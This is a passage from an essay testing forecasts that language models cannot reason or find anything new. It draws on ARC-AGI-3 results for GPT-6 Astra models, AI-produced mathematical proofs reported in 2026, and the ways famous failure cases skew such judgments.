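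The broadest forecasts concern reasoning and discovery. In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which string together bits of language "without any reference to meaning". They were writing about meaning and about the costs and harms of large models, but many people have since used the phrase to argue that a language model can only repeat or recombine what it has read, and so can't solve problems that are new to it.

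ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, puts a model into small interactive environments, like simple computer games, where it has to find out for itself what its actions do and what the goal is. At launch, people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September. On 96 percent of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the same standard set-up in November, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

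Some of the earlier failures had more to do with the test's set-up than with the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on the official set-up. The Decoder reported that this set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model could not build on its earlier conclusions. The later standard set-up lets a model keep notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that also preserves its internal reasoning between moves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with such an adapter.

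ARC Prize prefers the standard set-up because it lets the foundation compare models from different companies on equal terms. But the higher score is the relevant one for a claim about what such models can do.

ARC Prize found in September that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar environments into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, said in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that this vindicated nearly a decade of arguing that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He called the system impressive, but wrote that nobody outside the company knew how it worked or how robust the ability was, and that he expected trouble with open-ended tasks.

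Marcus may be right that good reasoning requires explicit symbols, but that wouldn't support the forecast that language models can't reason, because a language model can write symbols down and read them back. The notes that ARC Prize describes are text. OpenAI has published too little about the system to rule out other components, so we can't tell from the results how much the transformer contributed.

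The claim that language models find nothing new has fared worse. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt, who follows AI closely, estimated that models then performed at "about the level of a contest problem". He was assessing existing models, not arguing from architecture, but The Algorithmic Bridge notes that his estimate was obsolete by May.

On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in a plane. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant area of mathematics. Human mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

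On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first impressions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years trying to prove the conjecture. She complained that the paper was nearly impossible to read without AI help, but also wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which was neither of the two she named as the familiar options.

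Another of the 372 results is even harder to explain as repetition. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer can carry out any operation efficiently if it has access to a suitable source of yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's paper proves that it can. Most experts expected the opposite, so a system that only repeated the prevailing view in its training text would have answered no.

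In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Aaronson, who bet that the proof would stand, reported the news in a post ironically titled *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

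One can still define reasoning so that no language model does it, for example by requiring consciousness or a human kind of understanding. Proofs and test scores can't refute the claim that models don't reason in that sense, but the claim also doesn't predict that a model will fail at any particular task.

Success in mathematics doesn't carry over to every task. Lean can check a proof automatically, so developers can train a model on enormous numbers of attempts, but most everyday requests have no such checker. Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. A prediction in 2023 that models would do best where a program can check the answer would have been largely right so far.

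### Why famous cases mislead

We can't work out how often arguments from architecture succeed by counting these cases, because they are famous, and famous failures attract developers' attention. The strawberry failure became a popular joke, which gave companies a strong reason to fix it. They also had a strong reason to fix negation after the 2023 forecast that it was unlikely to improve soon. A failure that nobody writes about may last much longer, even if its cause is just as easy to remove.

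Correct predictions also tend to be overlooked. A model without web access has no information about events after its training data ends, one without a clock can't tell the time, and text that no longer fits into a model's input has no effect on its answer. These predictions follow from how the systems work and are reliable, but nobody cites them as successes for arguments from architecture because nobody disputed them.

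There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who want to show that models are unreliable look for questions that still go wrong and publish those. The variants of the strawberry question came from such a search. They prove that failures exist, but the failure rate could be one in five or one in 5,000.

Altabaa and colleagues avoided much of this by scoring seven theories on the same list of tasks, including dull ones. Informal forecasts about chatbots seldom get such a test because forecasters rarely list in advance the tasks they expect models to fail.
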